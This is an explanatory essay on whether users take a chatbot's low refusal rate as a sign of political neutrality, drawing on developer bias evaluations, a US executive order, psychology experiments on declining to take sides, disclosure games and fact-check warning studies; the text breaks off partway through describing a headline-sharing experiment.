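# Do Users Read the Absence of Refusals as Neutrality?

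## What a refusal is and who says fewer refusals mean less bias

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to reply to users. Most chatbots refuse to help with a crime, and some also refuse requests about abortion, immigration or a particular politician. Developers disagree about whether refusing political requests is a fault or a safeguard, and a few advertise a low number of refusals as a sign that their model is less biased than its rivals.

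Do users conclude that a chatbot is neutral when it answers whatever they ask, and would they be right to? Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which researchers vary how often a model refuses and then ask people how neutral they find it. Much of the evidence on users therefore comes from analogous cases, and it is easy to misread unless the terms are clearly defined.

### Four replies to one question

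The political scientist Andrew Hall and his coauthors asked several models whether the United States should abolish the death penalty or retain it, as Hall recounts in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025). A model can avoid giving a verdict on this question in at least four ways. The sample replies here are invented.

| Kind of reply | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to do what the user asked, with or without a reason | "I'm not able to discuss whether the death penalty should exist." |
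| Hedge | The model engages with the question but avoids a position by stressing complexity or uncertainty | "This is a complicated issue that people feel strongly about. Much depends on your values." |
| Partial compliance | The model gives general information but leaves out the specific part requested | "The death penalty is legal in some US states and under federal law. Death sentences usually go through years of appeals." |
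| Balanced answer | The model sets out the main opposing positions without endorsing one | "Supporters hold that the worst murders deserve death and that the penalty may deter others. Opponents point to wrongful convictions, uneven sentencing and the alternative of life in prison." |

All four replies withhold a verdict, but only one is a refusal. People arguing about refusals and bias often confuse withholding a verdict with refusing to discuss the matter.

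The right label also depends on the request. If a user asks for a persuasive essay in favor of abolition and gets the balanced answer above, that answer is partial compliance, because it gives general information instead of the essay.

A model's refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of prompts that it refuses, and a permissive model is one that refuses few requests compared with others given the same prompts. Refusal asymmetry is the difference between a model's refusal rates on matched prompts about opposing sides or groups. Suppose one model refuses 30 of 100 requests to criticize Democrats and 30 of 100 requests to criticize Republicans. Its refusal rate is 30% and its asymmetry is zero. A second model refuses none of the requests about Democrats and 6 of the 100 about Republicans. Its refusal rate is only 3%, but it treats the parties differently, with an asymmetry of 6 percentage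 points.

Content slant is a lean towards one side in the answers a model gives, and neither number measures it. Perceived slant is the lean that human readers report seeing in those answers. Perceived neutrality is a user's broader judgement that the model as a whole favors no side.

### How refusals arise

A refusal can have several causes, and the user sees only the result. According to the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trains Grok to refuse requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm or commit a crime. It first trains the model to imitate good replies, then rewards better ones. According to the earlier *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the replies to imitate include reasoning about xAI's refusal policy, and the later stage mixes harmful requests with harmless ones so that the model learns where the boundary lies.

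In addition to training the model, xAI gives it a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before a conversation starts. xAI uses this prompt partly to prevent over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. On some of its services, xAI also runs filters outside the model for topics such as self-harm and biological weapons. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) explain that such filters generally monitor a model's inputs or outputs, using fixed lists or a separate classifier.

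What a model refuses depends on its provider's policy, and these policies differ on politics in particular. xAI sets the limit at lawbreaking and severe harm. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has trained its models on written character traits since early 2024. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) publishes examples of these traits, including one against producing rhetoric for political ads or propaganda. That trait could lead a model to refuse some campaign work that xAI's Grok would accept, whichever party the work is for.

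The layers make it harder to infer a model's politics from its refusals. A filter may block a question that the model would have answered evenly, and the same model may decline a question in one app and answer it in another.

Grok is permissive only in a relative sense. Its reputation for answering anything rests on controversial questions, and it refuses many other requests. In xAI's own general test, Grok 4.6 complied with only 0.93% of harmful requests, and it refused 90.7% of a set of biology queries that were not malicious but could have helped with dangerous work.

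### Neutral, honest, useful

A user who gets a straight answer may conclude that the model is neutral, honest, or just useful. These judgements are easy to confuse, but in real cases one can hold without the others.

In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. The answer was neutral, but it left out something plainly true. Hall uses the case to argue that neutrality and truth are separate goals, and that neutrality is a virtue when values compete but a vice when the evidence is overwhelming.

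Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social media company Gab, was permissive but not neutral. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, and Arya gave conservative responses to almost every question. When asked to rate each party from 0 to 100, nearly every other chatbot either gave both parties 50 or did not respond, while Arya gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70. Arya may well be useful to someone who wants a conservative chatbot.

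People also confuse directness with honesty. Fox News reported that Grok answered a question with "yes", ChatGPT answered "no", and Gemini and Claude replied that the situation was too nuanced for a definite answer. Katie Miller, a talk-show host and former Trump administration adviser, posted that truth-seeking was Grok's best feature. But ChatGPT gave the opposite answer just as directly, so directness alone cannot have made Grok's answer true.

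Users' judgement of a model's usefulness is the one most likely to distort their other judgements of it. Someone who wanted an essay and got a refusal has reason to be annoyed, and may then rate the model lower on fairness and honesty too. Researchers who ask only whether people like or trust a chatbot cannot separate these judgements.

The idea that users read the absence of refusals as neutrality therefore contains three claims, and a study could find any of them false:

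1. **Users see permissive models as less biased.** If so, perceived neutrality should rise as a model refuses less, with the content of its answers held constant.
2. **Users see permissive models as more honest.** Here the measure is whether people think the model is candid with them, which they could believe of a model they also consider partisan. Plenty of readers think this of newspaper columnists.
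3. **Users infer a model's values from which topics it declines.** What matters in this case is the pattern of refusals more than their number.

The claim about values can conflict with the claim about bias. If people read meaning into particular refusals, a model that declines three requests, all from one side, might look more partisan than a model that declines thirty spread evenly across both sides. A company that cut its refusal rate but kept those three refusals would then have done little to make its model look less partisan.

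### What the developers say

In *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI promised that its chatbot would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. It also wrote of building tools useful to people of all political views. It did not say that answering such questions would give Grok that broad appeal, though a reader could easily infer the connection.

Musk has promoted Grok more as truthful than as neutral. When he launched Grok 3, he promised a chatbot that would put truth ahead of political correctness, according to Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025). In early testing, Axios found that Grok 3 handled controversial questions much as its rivals did, though in some cases it was more likely to present both sides where other systems gave definitive answers.

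xAI still makes this connection. In the Grok 4.20 card, from April 2026, it called the model "truth-seeking" and described training it to refuse unlawful requests "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". In the Grok 4.6 card, from August 2026, a single sentence about system prompts covers both honesty and avoiding over-refusal. What neither card contains is a test of political slant. The section on behavior in the August card lists neutrality among the qualities at stake, but the two tests in it measure lying under pressure and sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a user who is wrong.

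xAI does profess "political neutrality", as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* notes. The Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive system prompts that xAI had used, and concluded that the company had pushed the public version's answers to the right. If that is correct, a developer can move a model's content slant by editing its instructions, whether or not the model refuses any more or less than before.

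Meta made the link to bias outright. In Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the April 2025 announcement of its Llama 4 models, a section on bias opens by conceding that leading models have historically leaned left on debated topics. Meta then describes making Llama "more responsive so that it answers questions" as part of the work of removing that bias, and it reports three results:

- Refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2%.
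- "Unequal response refusals" made up less than 1% on a set of debated questions.
- Llama 4 answered with a strong political lean about as often as Grok did, and half as often as Llama 3.3.

In the terms used above, these are a refusal rate, something close to a refusal asymmetry, and a measure of content slant. Only the last two bear directly on whether a model favors a side. Meta listed the refusal rate first and, without explaining why, treated it as an improvement on bias in its own right. It also did not describe the questions or the scoring, so outsiders cannot check the figures from the announcement.

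Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) grouped Meta with Grok for offering models that answer prompts others refuse. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that refusals are an important part of making a model usable for many people, and that he did not see why Meta would advertise having fewer.

OpenAI was more guarded that October. Its researchers wrote about 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), covering 100 topics in five versions each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model scored the replies on five kinds of bias. One of these is "political refusals", which OpenAI defines as declining a political query without a valid justification under its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Refusals that those rules justify don't count as bias, and OpenAI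 found the other kind rare. Its models more often showed bias by voicing opinions as their own, covering one side more fully than the other, or amplifying a user's charged language.

Anthropic followed in November with a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair covered the same topic from opposing political perspectives, and the tasks ranged from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing perspectives, and refusals. Anthropic introduced all three measures as ways to detect "different manifestations of political bias", but in its results it described a low refusal rate more modestly, as a sign of willingness to engage. Grok 4 refused almost nothing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, and Llama 4 refused 9%, the most of the six models tested.

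That last figure seems inconsistent with Meta's "below 2%". But the two companies used different prompts, and Anthropic was testing a competitor with its own model as the grader, so Meta's number may still be right. The gap shows that a refusal rate means little without the prompts used to measure it. Public trackers such as SpeechMap try to reduce this problem by giving many models the same requests.

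OpenAI and Anthropic both count it against a model if it refuses a political question, and neither wants the model to volunteer a political opinion. Both are aiming for balanced answers, a goal that Meta's headline figure obscures. A model could stop refusing entirely and still give badly unbalanced answers. Anthropic has continued to measure refusals, and Hall notes that its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports refusal rates alongside even-handedness and opposing perspectives.

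### What the US government requires

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to take a party's side or slant their answers towards what the order calls "ideological dogmas", such as DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order treats honesty and neutrality as separate requirements, but public arguments about chatbots often conflate them.

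The order mentions refusals once, in the preamble, where one of its examples of bias is a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people while complying with the same request for people of other races. The objection is to unequal refusals, so it would not apply to a model that refused such requests for every race. Neither of the two principles requires a low refusal rate.

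The policy is still in force. The White House budget office (OMB) issued instructions to agencies in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The instructions do not bind agencies that obtain a model under a free, open-source license, though those agencies should still check how far the model fits the principles. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 2026 letter to its contracting staff, repeated that agencies must write both principles into all new solicitations and orders for language models.

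*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the guidance runs until December 11, 2027, and that agencies must give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Under the order, a vendor that fails to fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal. Because a complaint can start that process, what users perceive as bias can have commercial consequences for vendors.

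American conservatives are not the only ones concerned about uneven refusals. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which makes binding content decisions for Meta, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It compared how often they refused to write critical flyers and poems about the authorities in different jurisdictions, and found them significantly less likely to criticize regimes that restrict free expression. The Board treats this as a problem for free speech. Like the executive order, it draws its conclusion from which requests the models refused. According to the claim about values, ordinary users make the same kind of inference.

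### The case for declining

A respectable opposing view is that declining to take sides is itself neutral. Anthropic's character traits express this view in the model's own voice on subjects such as abortion and gun control: "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion".

Fisher and colleagues go further and count outright refusal as one technique for approximating neutrality, which they argue can never be perfect. In their comparison of these techniques, refusal, written as *M(x)* = ∅ (the model *M* returns nothing for the input *x*), does well on safety, clarity and fairness but badly on usefulness and on the user's freedom to get the information they want. Presenting all reasonable viewpoints also does well on fairness, and it does better than refusal on usefulness and user freedom, but it is somewhat less clear and less safe. They add that refusing only one side's requests makes the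 system as a whole biased, a point their opponents would endorse.

The Brookings researchers also treat refusals as a safeguard. They asked each chatbot to choose an answer to every quiz question, and if it declined, they repeated the instruction up to five times. Most chatbots answered after one or two repeats, but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused. The researchers suggest that getting models to decline certain prompts, or to add context, may help counter politicization.

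The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused only 3% of the prompts in Anthropic's test. This is compatible with its quiz results because the quiz questions were about the model's own political preferences, while most of Anthropic's prompts were requests to write or analyze something for the user. A model can decline to give its own political opinions and still do nearly all the political tasks users give it. Recognizing this resolves much of the disagreement over refusals.

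Fisher and colleagues and OpenAI still disagree about flat refusals to discuss a subject. Suppose a model refuses to discuss the death penalty with anyone, whichever answer they seem to want. Fisher and colleagues would count that as an approximation of neutrality, while OpenAI would score it as political bias unless its own rules allowed the refusal.

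## What people infer when someone will not take a side

Whether a flat refusal counts as neutral depends partly on how people interpret it. Psychologists have studied how people react when politicians, colleagues, friends and strangers decline to take a side on a divisive issue. Observers seldom give these speakers much credit for neutrality. They may suspect a hidden opinion, and in several experiments they trusted the speaker less than someone who openly disagreed with them.

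*When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports eleven experiments with 4,383 participants. Some speakers in the experiments refused to discuss an issue ("I'd rather not get into it right now"). Others hedged, saying the issue was complex and they couldn't take a side. The findings therefore apply to hedges as well as refusals.

### Guessing at a hidden opinion

In Experiment 1a, 301 people each read one of three short stories about a public figure. A county judge is asked in an internet forum about abortion, a businessman is asked at a press conference about football players who kneel during the national anthem, and an elected representative is asked at a town hall about Confederate statues. All three reply that the issue is complex and that they can't take a side at this time. Within each story, Silver and Shaw varied only the audience, which was mostly liberal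 in one version and mostly conservative in the other.

Participants then guessed the speaker's real opinion on a scale from -3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative), with 0 as neutral. The same words made the speaker seem conservative to participants when the audience was liberal (an average guess of +1.11) and liberal when the audience was conservative (-0.89). This pattern held in all three stories.

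People making these guesses reason that a speaker who agreed with the audience could have said so truthfully and pleased everyone, so a speaker who takes no side probably disagrees.

A second experiment, with 430 people, found the same pattern for an English professor at a department meeting and a cousin at a family barbecue. The effect shrank when participants watched news clips of real people. For a clip of the singer AJ McLean, the average guesses were +0.38 and -0.34. For a clip of the owner of the Kansas City Chiefs football team, they were +0.24 and -0.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Silver and Shaw suggest that viewers already assumed a wealthy team owner would be conservative. If so, people infer less from a speaker's silence when they think they already know the speaker's politics.

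### Trusting an open opponent more

People can guess that someone disagrees with them and still trust that person. To measure trust, Silver and Shaw had 401 people read about a businessman considering a run for office. In one version he says he can't take a side on the anthem protests, and in the other he openly disagrees with his audience. Participants rated his sincerity, trustworthiness and honesty from 1 to 7. His average rating was 3.48 when he took no side and 5.39 when he disagreed.

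Some of that gap could have come from participants who liked the opinion he expressed, so Silver and Shaw looked separately at the 181 people who shared the audience's view and disagreed with him whenever he spoke up. These participants also trusted him more when he spoke up (5.01) than when he did not (3.25), but they were not significantly more willing to vote for him.

Speaking up also moved people's guesses about his opinion further from neutral. In front of a liberal audience, for instance, the average guess was +1.95 when he disagreed openly and +1.08 when he took no side. Speaking up therefore made him look both more honest and more one-sided. If users judge chatbots the same way, a model that answers everything could gain a reputation for honesty but not for neutrality.

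Two more experiments used real money. In one, 600 people said whether ordinary citizens should be allowed to own guns. An anonymous partner saw each person's answer and then agreed, disagreed or declined to take a side. Participants rated how much they trusted the partner and played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other.

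Participants trusted partners who declined to take a side less than partners who disagreed with them, but cooperated with both at about the same rate. Average trust was 5.27 for partners who agreed, 5.07 for those who disagreed and 4.20 for those who declined. About 90% of participants cooperated with a partner who agreed, 73% with one who disagreed and 71% with one who declined, and the difference between the last two figures is well within chance.

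In the other experiment, 402 participants had to choose between a partner who disagreed with them about guns and one who had declined to take a side, and 61% chose the one who disagreed. That preference is weaker than the trust ratings alone would suggest.

### When silence looks strategic

Silver and Shaw argue that observers distrust the speaker because they think the speaker is hiding an opinion to protect a reputation. If so, the distrust should fade when the speaker has no reputation to protect or no opinion to hide. Silver and Shaw tested both predictions.

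In the first test, 499 people read about a county judge who answers a question on gun control with "Consider me neutral." The judge is either two weeks from an election or two weeks from retirement. Average trust was 3.19 for the candidate and 3.86 for the retiree. Participants suspected the candidate of disagreeing with them, but on average they took the retiree to be neutral. Removing the electoral motive raised trust, but even the retiree's rating was just below the middle of the scale.

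In the second experiment, 525 people read about a businesswoman running for office who won't take a side on border security. One group also learned that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral on the issue. Trust in her was 5.02 in that group and 3.04 among people who weren't told. The higher score was close to the 5.21 she received when she openly disagreed. Her public answer was the same whether or not people knew what she had told her husband, so they cannot be objecting to the evasive answer itself. But listeners rarely get such good evidence of what a speaker really thinks.

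A speaker can also give a reason for not taking a side. In another experiment, 548 people imagined a new acquaintance joining a group of friends talking about gun control. The friends shared the participant's view, and the acquaintance either disagreed or declined to take a side. The table gives the average ratings.

| What the acquaintance does | Trust | Seems informed |
|---|---|---|
| Openly disagrees | 5.29 | 4.19 |
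| Declines and pleads ignorance | 5.04 | 2.79 |
| Declines and says both sides have good arguments | 4.97 | 4.69 |
| Declines and says they try not to talk politics with friends | 4.80 | 4.10 |
| Declines without a reason | 4.46 | 4.33 |

Pleading ignorance closed most of the gap in trust but made the acquaintance seem much less competent. Saying that both sides had good arguments made the acquaintance seem better informed than anyone else in the experiment, and almost as trustworthy as someone who openly disagreed. This reply is still a hedge, since it gives none of those arguments. Silver and Shaw think a fuller explanation might do better, but they did not test one.

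Most people do not foresee that staying silent can hurt them. Silver and Shaw asked 495 people how they would handle a lunch with coworkers who disagreed with them and whose trust they needed to win a promotion. About 63% said they would try to stay out of the disagreement, and 75% thought saying so briefly would work better than giving an explanation. A developer who gives a chatbot a curt refusal message may be relying on the same mistaken intuition.

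### Claiming neutrality and opting out

*Indifferent or Impartial?* (Ruttan, DeCelles and Adams) reports eleven later studies of people who say outright that they are neutral. Observers rated them about as immoral as people who openly disagreed with the observers' views. In one of the studies, described by Kelly (2026) in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, 605 people imagined a holiday dinner where the conversation turns to a proposed drug injection site. They saw the neutral guest as more strategic, apathetic and indecisive than guests who took a side.

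The neutral guest averaged 4.28 out of 7 for "moral", compared with 4.23 for a guest who disagreed with the participant and 5.23 for one who agreed. But the neutral guest scored only 4.56 for "honest", compared with 5.21 for the one who disagreed. Silver and Shaw's trust ratings depend heavily on honesty, which helps explain why they found silence worse than disagreement, while Ruttan and colleagues found neutrality about as bad as disagreement.

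The two teams disagree more about the cause. If people distrust neutrality because they suspect hidden opposition, the penalty should disappear once researchers control for the opinion observers attribute to the speaker. Ruttan and colleagues did this in several studies, and the penalty remained. On average, their observers thought the neutral speaker was roughly neutral.

Perceived apathy seems to be part of the explanation. In the dinner study, participants who thought the guest didn't care about the issue gave lower moral ratings. The evidence on strategic motives depended on the method of analysis. In another study, 500 people judged a colleague who stayed neutral on a sexual harassment complaint. The colleague was rated highest, at 4.12 out of 7, when they said they lacked the information to decide. Ratings for the other reasons, including indecision and not caring, averaged between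 3.17 and 3.52.

A speaker's apparent motive still affects how people judge neutrality. Ruttan and colleagues told some of their 1,500 participants that a coworker wanted to impress the boss and other coworkers. Participants who weren't told this rated a neutral coworker as more moral than one who disagreed with them, but the difference disappeared among those who were told. Strategic concealment therefore explains part of the dislike of neutral speakers, but probably not all of it.

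Reactions to neutrality also depend on the topic. People thought less of an acquaintance for being neutral about affirmative action, but not about online courses. By the same logic, a chatbot that won't choose between two laptops should arouse less suspicion than one that won't discuss abortion.

#### Are observers right to be suspicious?

People who claim to be neutral often have a view. Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral* reports a study in which 59% of participants said they would claim to be neutral on affirmative action in a conversation at work, but only 23% were neutral in private. Even if every truly neutral person claimed to be neutral, about three in five of the claims would be false.

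People also hide some opinions more than others. Ruttan and colleagues asked 298 people to send a partner a message about affirmative action. In private, 28% opposed it and 61% favored it, but in their messages only 14% said they opposed it and 52% said they favored it. Opponents were the minority in this group, so an observer who took a claim of neutrality as a sign of the less popular opinion would have been wrong about many individuals, but right that opponents were more likely than supporters to hide their view.

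#### Why opting out did so well

Claiming to be neutral is one way to avoid taking a side. Another is to opt out of the conversation, which is closer to a chatbot's refusal. Ruttan and colleagues compared the two in a study about a colleague and immigration, with ratings from 1 to 7:

| What the colleague does | Moral | Trustworthy | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the participant | 5.74 | 5.71 | 6.02 |
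| Opts out | 5.48 | 5.44 | 5.87 |
| Disagrees with the participant | 4.57 | 4.50 | 5.24 |
| Claims to be neutral | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.58 |

The colleague who opted out did about as well as the one who agreed, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant. This seems to contradict Silver and Shaw, whose silent speakers did worse than open opponents. The choice of measure can't explain the discrepancy, because both teams asked about honesty and trustworthiness, and the colleague who opted out scored highly on both.

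Wording explains some of it. Several of Silver and Shaw's speakers made claims about their own minds, such as "I'm not sure what I think," as did the neutral speakers in another of Ruttan and colleagues' studies, who said things like "I don't really have a view on it." A listener can disbelieve a claim to have no view, but someone who simply opts out hasn't made that claim. This would explain why opting out did better than claiming neutrality even though participants guessed nearly the same private opinion in both cases (3.71 and 3.60 on a seven-point scale).

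But wording can't be the whole explanation. In the gun-control experiment, the acquaintance who declined without giving a reason said only "I'd really rather not take sides on that issue right now." That is close to opting out, and it still reduced trust. Trust also fell when participants saw only an on-screen message that the anonymous partner had declined.

The audience is a more likely explanation. In all of Silver and Shaw's experiments, the speaker faced listeners with a known opinion, or a partner who had just stated one, so silence suggested disagreement with that opinion. The accounts of the immigration study mention a colleague but no group with a known opinion, and without one, silence doesn't suggest any particular view.

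The workplace setting probably also helped. Many people think politics does not belong at work, so a colleague who opts out has an innocent excuse. Rotman Insights Hub cautions that opting out may be appropriate only in certain situations, such as the workplace.

This reconciliation is partly inference, since the later paper's supplement does not include the exact opt-out line. An experiment could test it by having speakers with and without a known audience give the same refusal.

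### Why silence should be bad news

Psychological experiments with invented speakers can't show whether observers are too suspicious or not suspicious enough, because an invented speaker has no real opinion to check their guesses against. Economists have studied silence using games that have a right answer. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) used a game with two players, a sender and a receiver.

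The sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one. The sender is like a company that knows how good its product is and can choose whether to publish the test results.

In theory, the receiver should treat silence as the worst possible news. Suppose that all five numbers are equally likely:

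1. If every sender stayed silent, the receiver's best guess would be the average, 3. Senders with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by revealing their number.
2. Once they reveal, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, so the best guess falls to 2. A sender with a 3 now gains by revealing.
3. Silence then means 1 or 2, and the average falls to 1.5. A sender with a 2 gains by revealing.
4. Only a sender with a 1 has no reason to speak, so the receiver should take silence to mean 1.

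Economists call this process unraveling. Silver and Shaw's participants seem to have reasoned the same way about the silent judge, assuming that anyone with something welcome to say would have said it.

Real players only partly followed the theory. Senders revealed nearly all the highest numbers, but some held back middling ones. This helped them, because receivers overestimated the number when a sender stayed silent.

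Jin and colleagues also found that receivers differed in how much they trusted the senders. Most saw through the senders' strategy either almost completely or hardly at all, so in the published paper they conclude that "many" receivers, rather than all, were insufficiently skeptical. Even people who shrewdly withheld bad numbers as senders were often naive as receivers.

When receivers learned the hidden number after every round, they made fewer mistakes, and senders eventually revealed all but the worst numbers. Players improved much more slowly when they got no immediate feedback or heard only about overall results. When they also kept the same role throughout, the improvement was no longer statistically significant.

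These results are compatible with Silver and Shaw's, because people can be suspicious of silence but not suspicious enough. The game also helps explain why businesses still withhold information in real markets. Jin and colleagues point out that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until the law required it.

### From people to chatbots

All the speakers in these experiments were people, so the results apply to a chatbot only by analogy, and the analogy is stronger on some points than on others.

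The analogy is weakest on audience. A chatbot talking to a new user doesn't know the user's politics, so its refusal can't be an attempt to placate that particular person. It is roughly like a speaker in front of a mixed crowd. Silver and Shaw suspect that a mixed crowd would still see silence as strategic but would struggle to tell which opinion the speaker was hiding, though they did not test this. If this holds for chatbots, a refusal could make users trust a model less without making it look either liberal or conservative. The exception is a user who has already shown their politics. If they have sent several messages in favor of gun rights, a refusal to discuss gun control might well look like tactful disagreement.

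The analogy is stronger on motive. A model's provider sells to people of every party and can lose customers if an answer offends some of them. Under the executive order on "woke AI", it can even lose a federal contract over such an answer. Users who think about the company may react to a refusal much as participants reacted to the judge who was running for re-election.

They also have to believe there is an opinion to hide. Someone who thinks software has no opinions may see a refusal as innocent, just as participants forgave the businesswoman once they knew she was neutral. Someone who already thinks the provider leans left or right may keep thinking so, as viewers seem to have done with the football team's owner. So the same refusal could look neutral to one user and partisan to another.

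Silver and Shaw suspect that people distrust silence less in judges, senior officials and journalists, whose jobs call for impartiality. Users who think of a chatbot as a kind of reference librarian might also excuse its silence for this reason. But this effect is unproven even for people, and the judge in Silver and Shaw's own experiment received poor trust ratings when running for re-election.

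Giving a reason may help, though a chatbot can't use some of the reasons that work for people. A model that has just explained gun laws in detail can't plausibly claim ignorance. It can cite a rule against giving political opinions, which resembles the acquaintance's policy of avoiding politics with friends. Silver and Shaw report that people who claimed ignorance or credited both sides were trusted clearly more than people who refused without giving a reason, but they report no clear gain for people who cited such a policy.

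In one of Ruttan and colleagues' studies, telling participants why people stay neutral had a small effect. Some participants first read that people who claim neutrality are often undecided or want more information, and that observers wrongly assume these people are being strategic. These participants rated a neutral colleague as more moral than one who disagreed with them, while participants who had not read this information rated the two alike. A provider that explained its refusal policy might see a similar benefit if users believed the explanation.

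A person can rarely prove that they would have stayed silent in front of a different audience, but a user can check a chatbot's consistency by asking the same question from the other side in a new conversation. If the model refuses both times, it is probably following a general rule, but if it refuses only once, there may be a refusal asymmetry. Most users probably won't run this test, but organizations can, as the Oversight Board did when it compared refusals to criticize different governments.

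The disclosure game needs more adjustment because it assumes that every silent sender has chosen to hide something, whereas a chatbot's refusal may come from an outside filter. Suppose that half of all senders never see their number and so must stay silent, and that the receiver can't tell which senders these are. In 100 games, these senders produce 50 silences, and their numbers average 3. Of the other 50 senders, the 20 or so with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, and their numbers average 1.5. The average across all 70 silences is about 2.6, so the receiver should guess that instead of 1. A refusal with several possible causes is therefore still bad news, but much less so than one that must be a choice to hide something.

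Users also have little chance to learn how much a refusal should worry them. Receivers in the game improved when they saw the hidden number after every round, but someone whose question a chatbot declines rarely finds out what the answer would have been.

The game differs even more from a chatbot conversation when the sender speaks. In the game, a revealed number is always true, so the receiver has nothing left to doubt. A chatbot's user has no such guarantee, because the chatbot can answer a question in full and still leave out an argument or favor one side.

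## What people infer when nothing is withheld or flagged

Suppose a user makes ten political requests and a chatbot answers them all. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows how much the user has learned about the chatbot's neutrality.

The user starts by considering three possibilities equally likely: the model is neutral, it leans towards one side through what it refuses, or it leans only in the content of its answers. Using invented figures, a model that leans through refusals has a 0.4 chance of refusing each request, and the other two have a 0.1 chance. The chance of answering all ten requests is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for each of those two, and 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, for the model that leans through refusals. The user multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

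| Kind of model | Probability before | Chance of refusing each request | Chance of ten answers | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 33.3% | 0.1 | 35% | 49.6% |
| Leans through refusals | 33.3% | 0.4 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Leans only in content | 33.3% | 0.1 | 35% | 49.6% |

The user is right to think better of the model, since the chance that it is biased in some way has fallen from 67% to about 50%. But slanted content has become more likely by the same amount as neutrality, because a model with slanted content answers just as readily as a neutral one. The absence of refusals is evidence only against bias in what the model refuses. The probability of neutrality stays at 50% even after a hundred answers in a row.

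A user who never considers that a model's answers may be slanted will be far too confident that it is neutral. Suppose they start with even odds between a neutral model and one that shows bias through refusals. Ten answers without a refusal will make them 98% sure that the model is neutral, which is the correct calculation if those are the only two possibilities. This may be why a permissive model looks neutral, if it does.

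The result depends on how often a model with slanted content refuses. Suppose a developer slants its model's answers and also trains it to refuse almost nothing, so that it refuses each request with probability 0.02. Ten answers without a refusal then lower the probability that the model is neutral to 30%. If the slanted model instead refuses twice as often as a neutral one, the same ten answers raise that probability to about 75%. So a lack of refusals is evidence of neutrality only if real models that refuse less also tend to have less slanted content.

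What users can infer also depends on which requests they make. The 0.4 might be an average of 0.1 for requests from the side the model favors and 0.7 for requests from the other side. Someone who makes only the favored side's requests would then learn nothing from ten answers, because all three kinds of model would be equally likely to give them. Many partisans probably ask mostly for things their own side wants.

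Of course, users also read the answers, which gives them some evidence about content, though a slanted answer can look complete.

### Headlines without a warning

People draw conclusions from missing flags, and the best evidence comes from fact-checking. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began attaching warnings to news stories that fact-checkers had disputed. Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so a story without a warning may have passed a check or never been checked. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, predicted that warnings on some headlines would make the rest more believable.

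Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine half of the true ones and half of the false ones, make no mistakes, and mark only those they find false. They mark 25 headlines. Of the 75 left, 50 are true, so an unmarked headline has a 67% chance of being true instead of 50%. If the fact-checkers also mark the 25 headlines they confirmed as true, only unchecked headlines remain unmarked, and the chance goes back to 50%.

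Pennycook and colleagues first asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them true and half fabricated. Some participants saw no warnings. For the rest, six of the twelve fabricated headlines carried Facebook's notice, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the average rating of a fabricated headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Average ratings of headlines without the notice rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for fabricated headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases were small, but about a third as large as the effect of the warning.

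A second experiment used a much more obvious mark, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all of whom sometimes shared political content online, saw 32 headlines and said which they would consider sharing. The researchers told them that Snopes, a fact-checking website, had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no marks, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third group saw those marks plus "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

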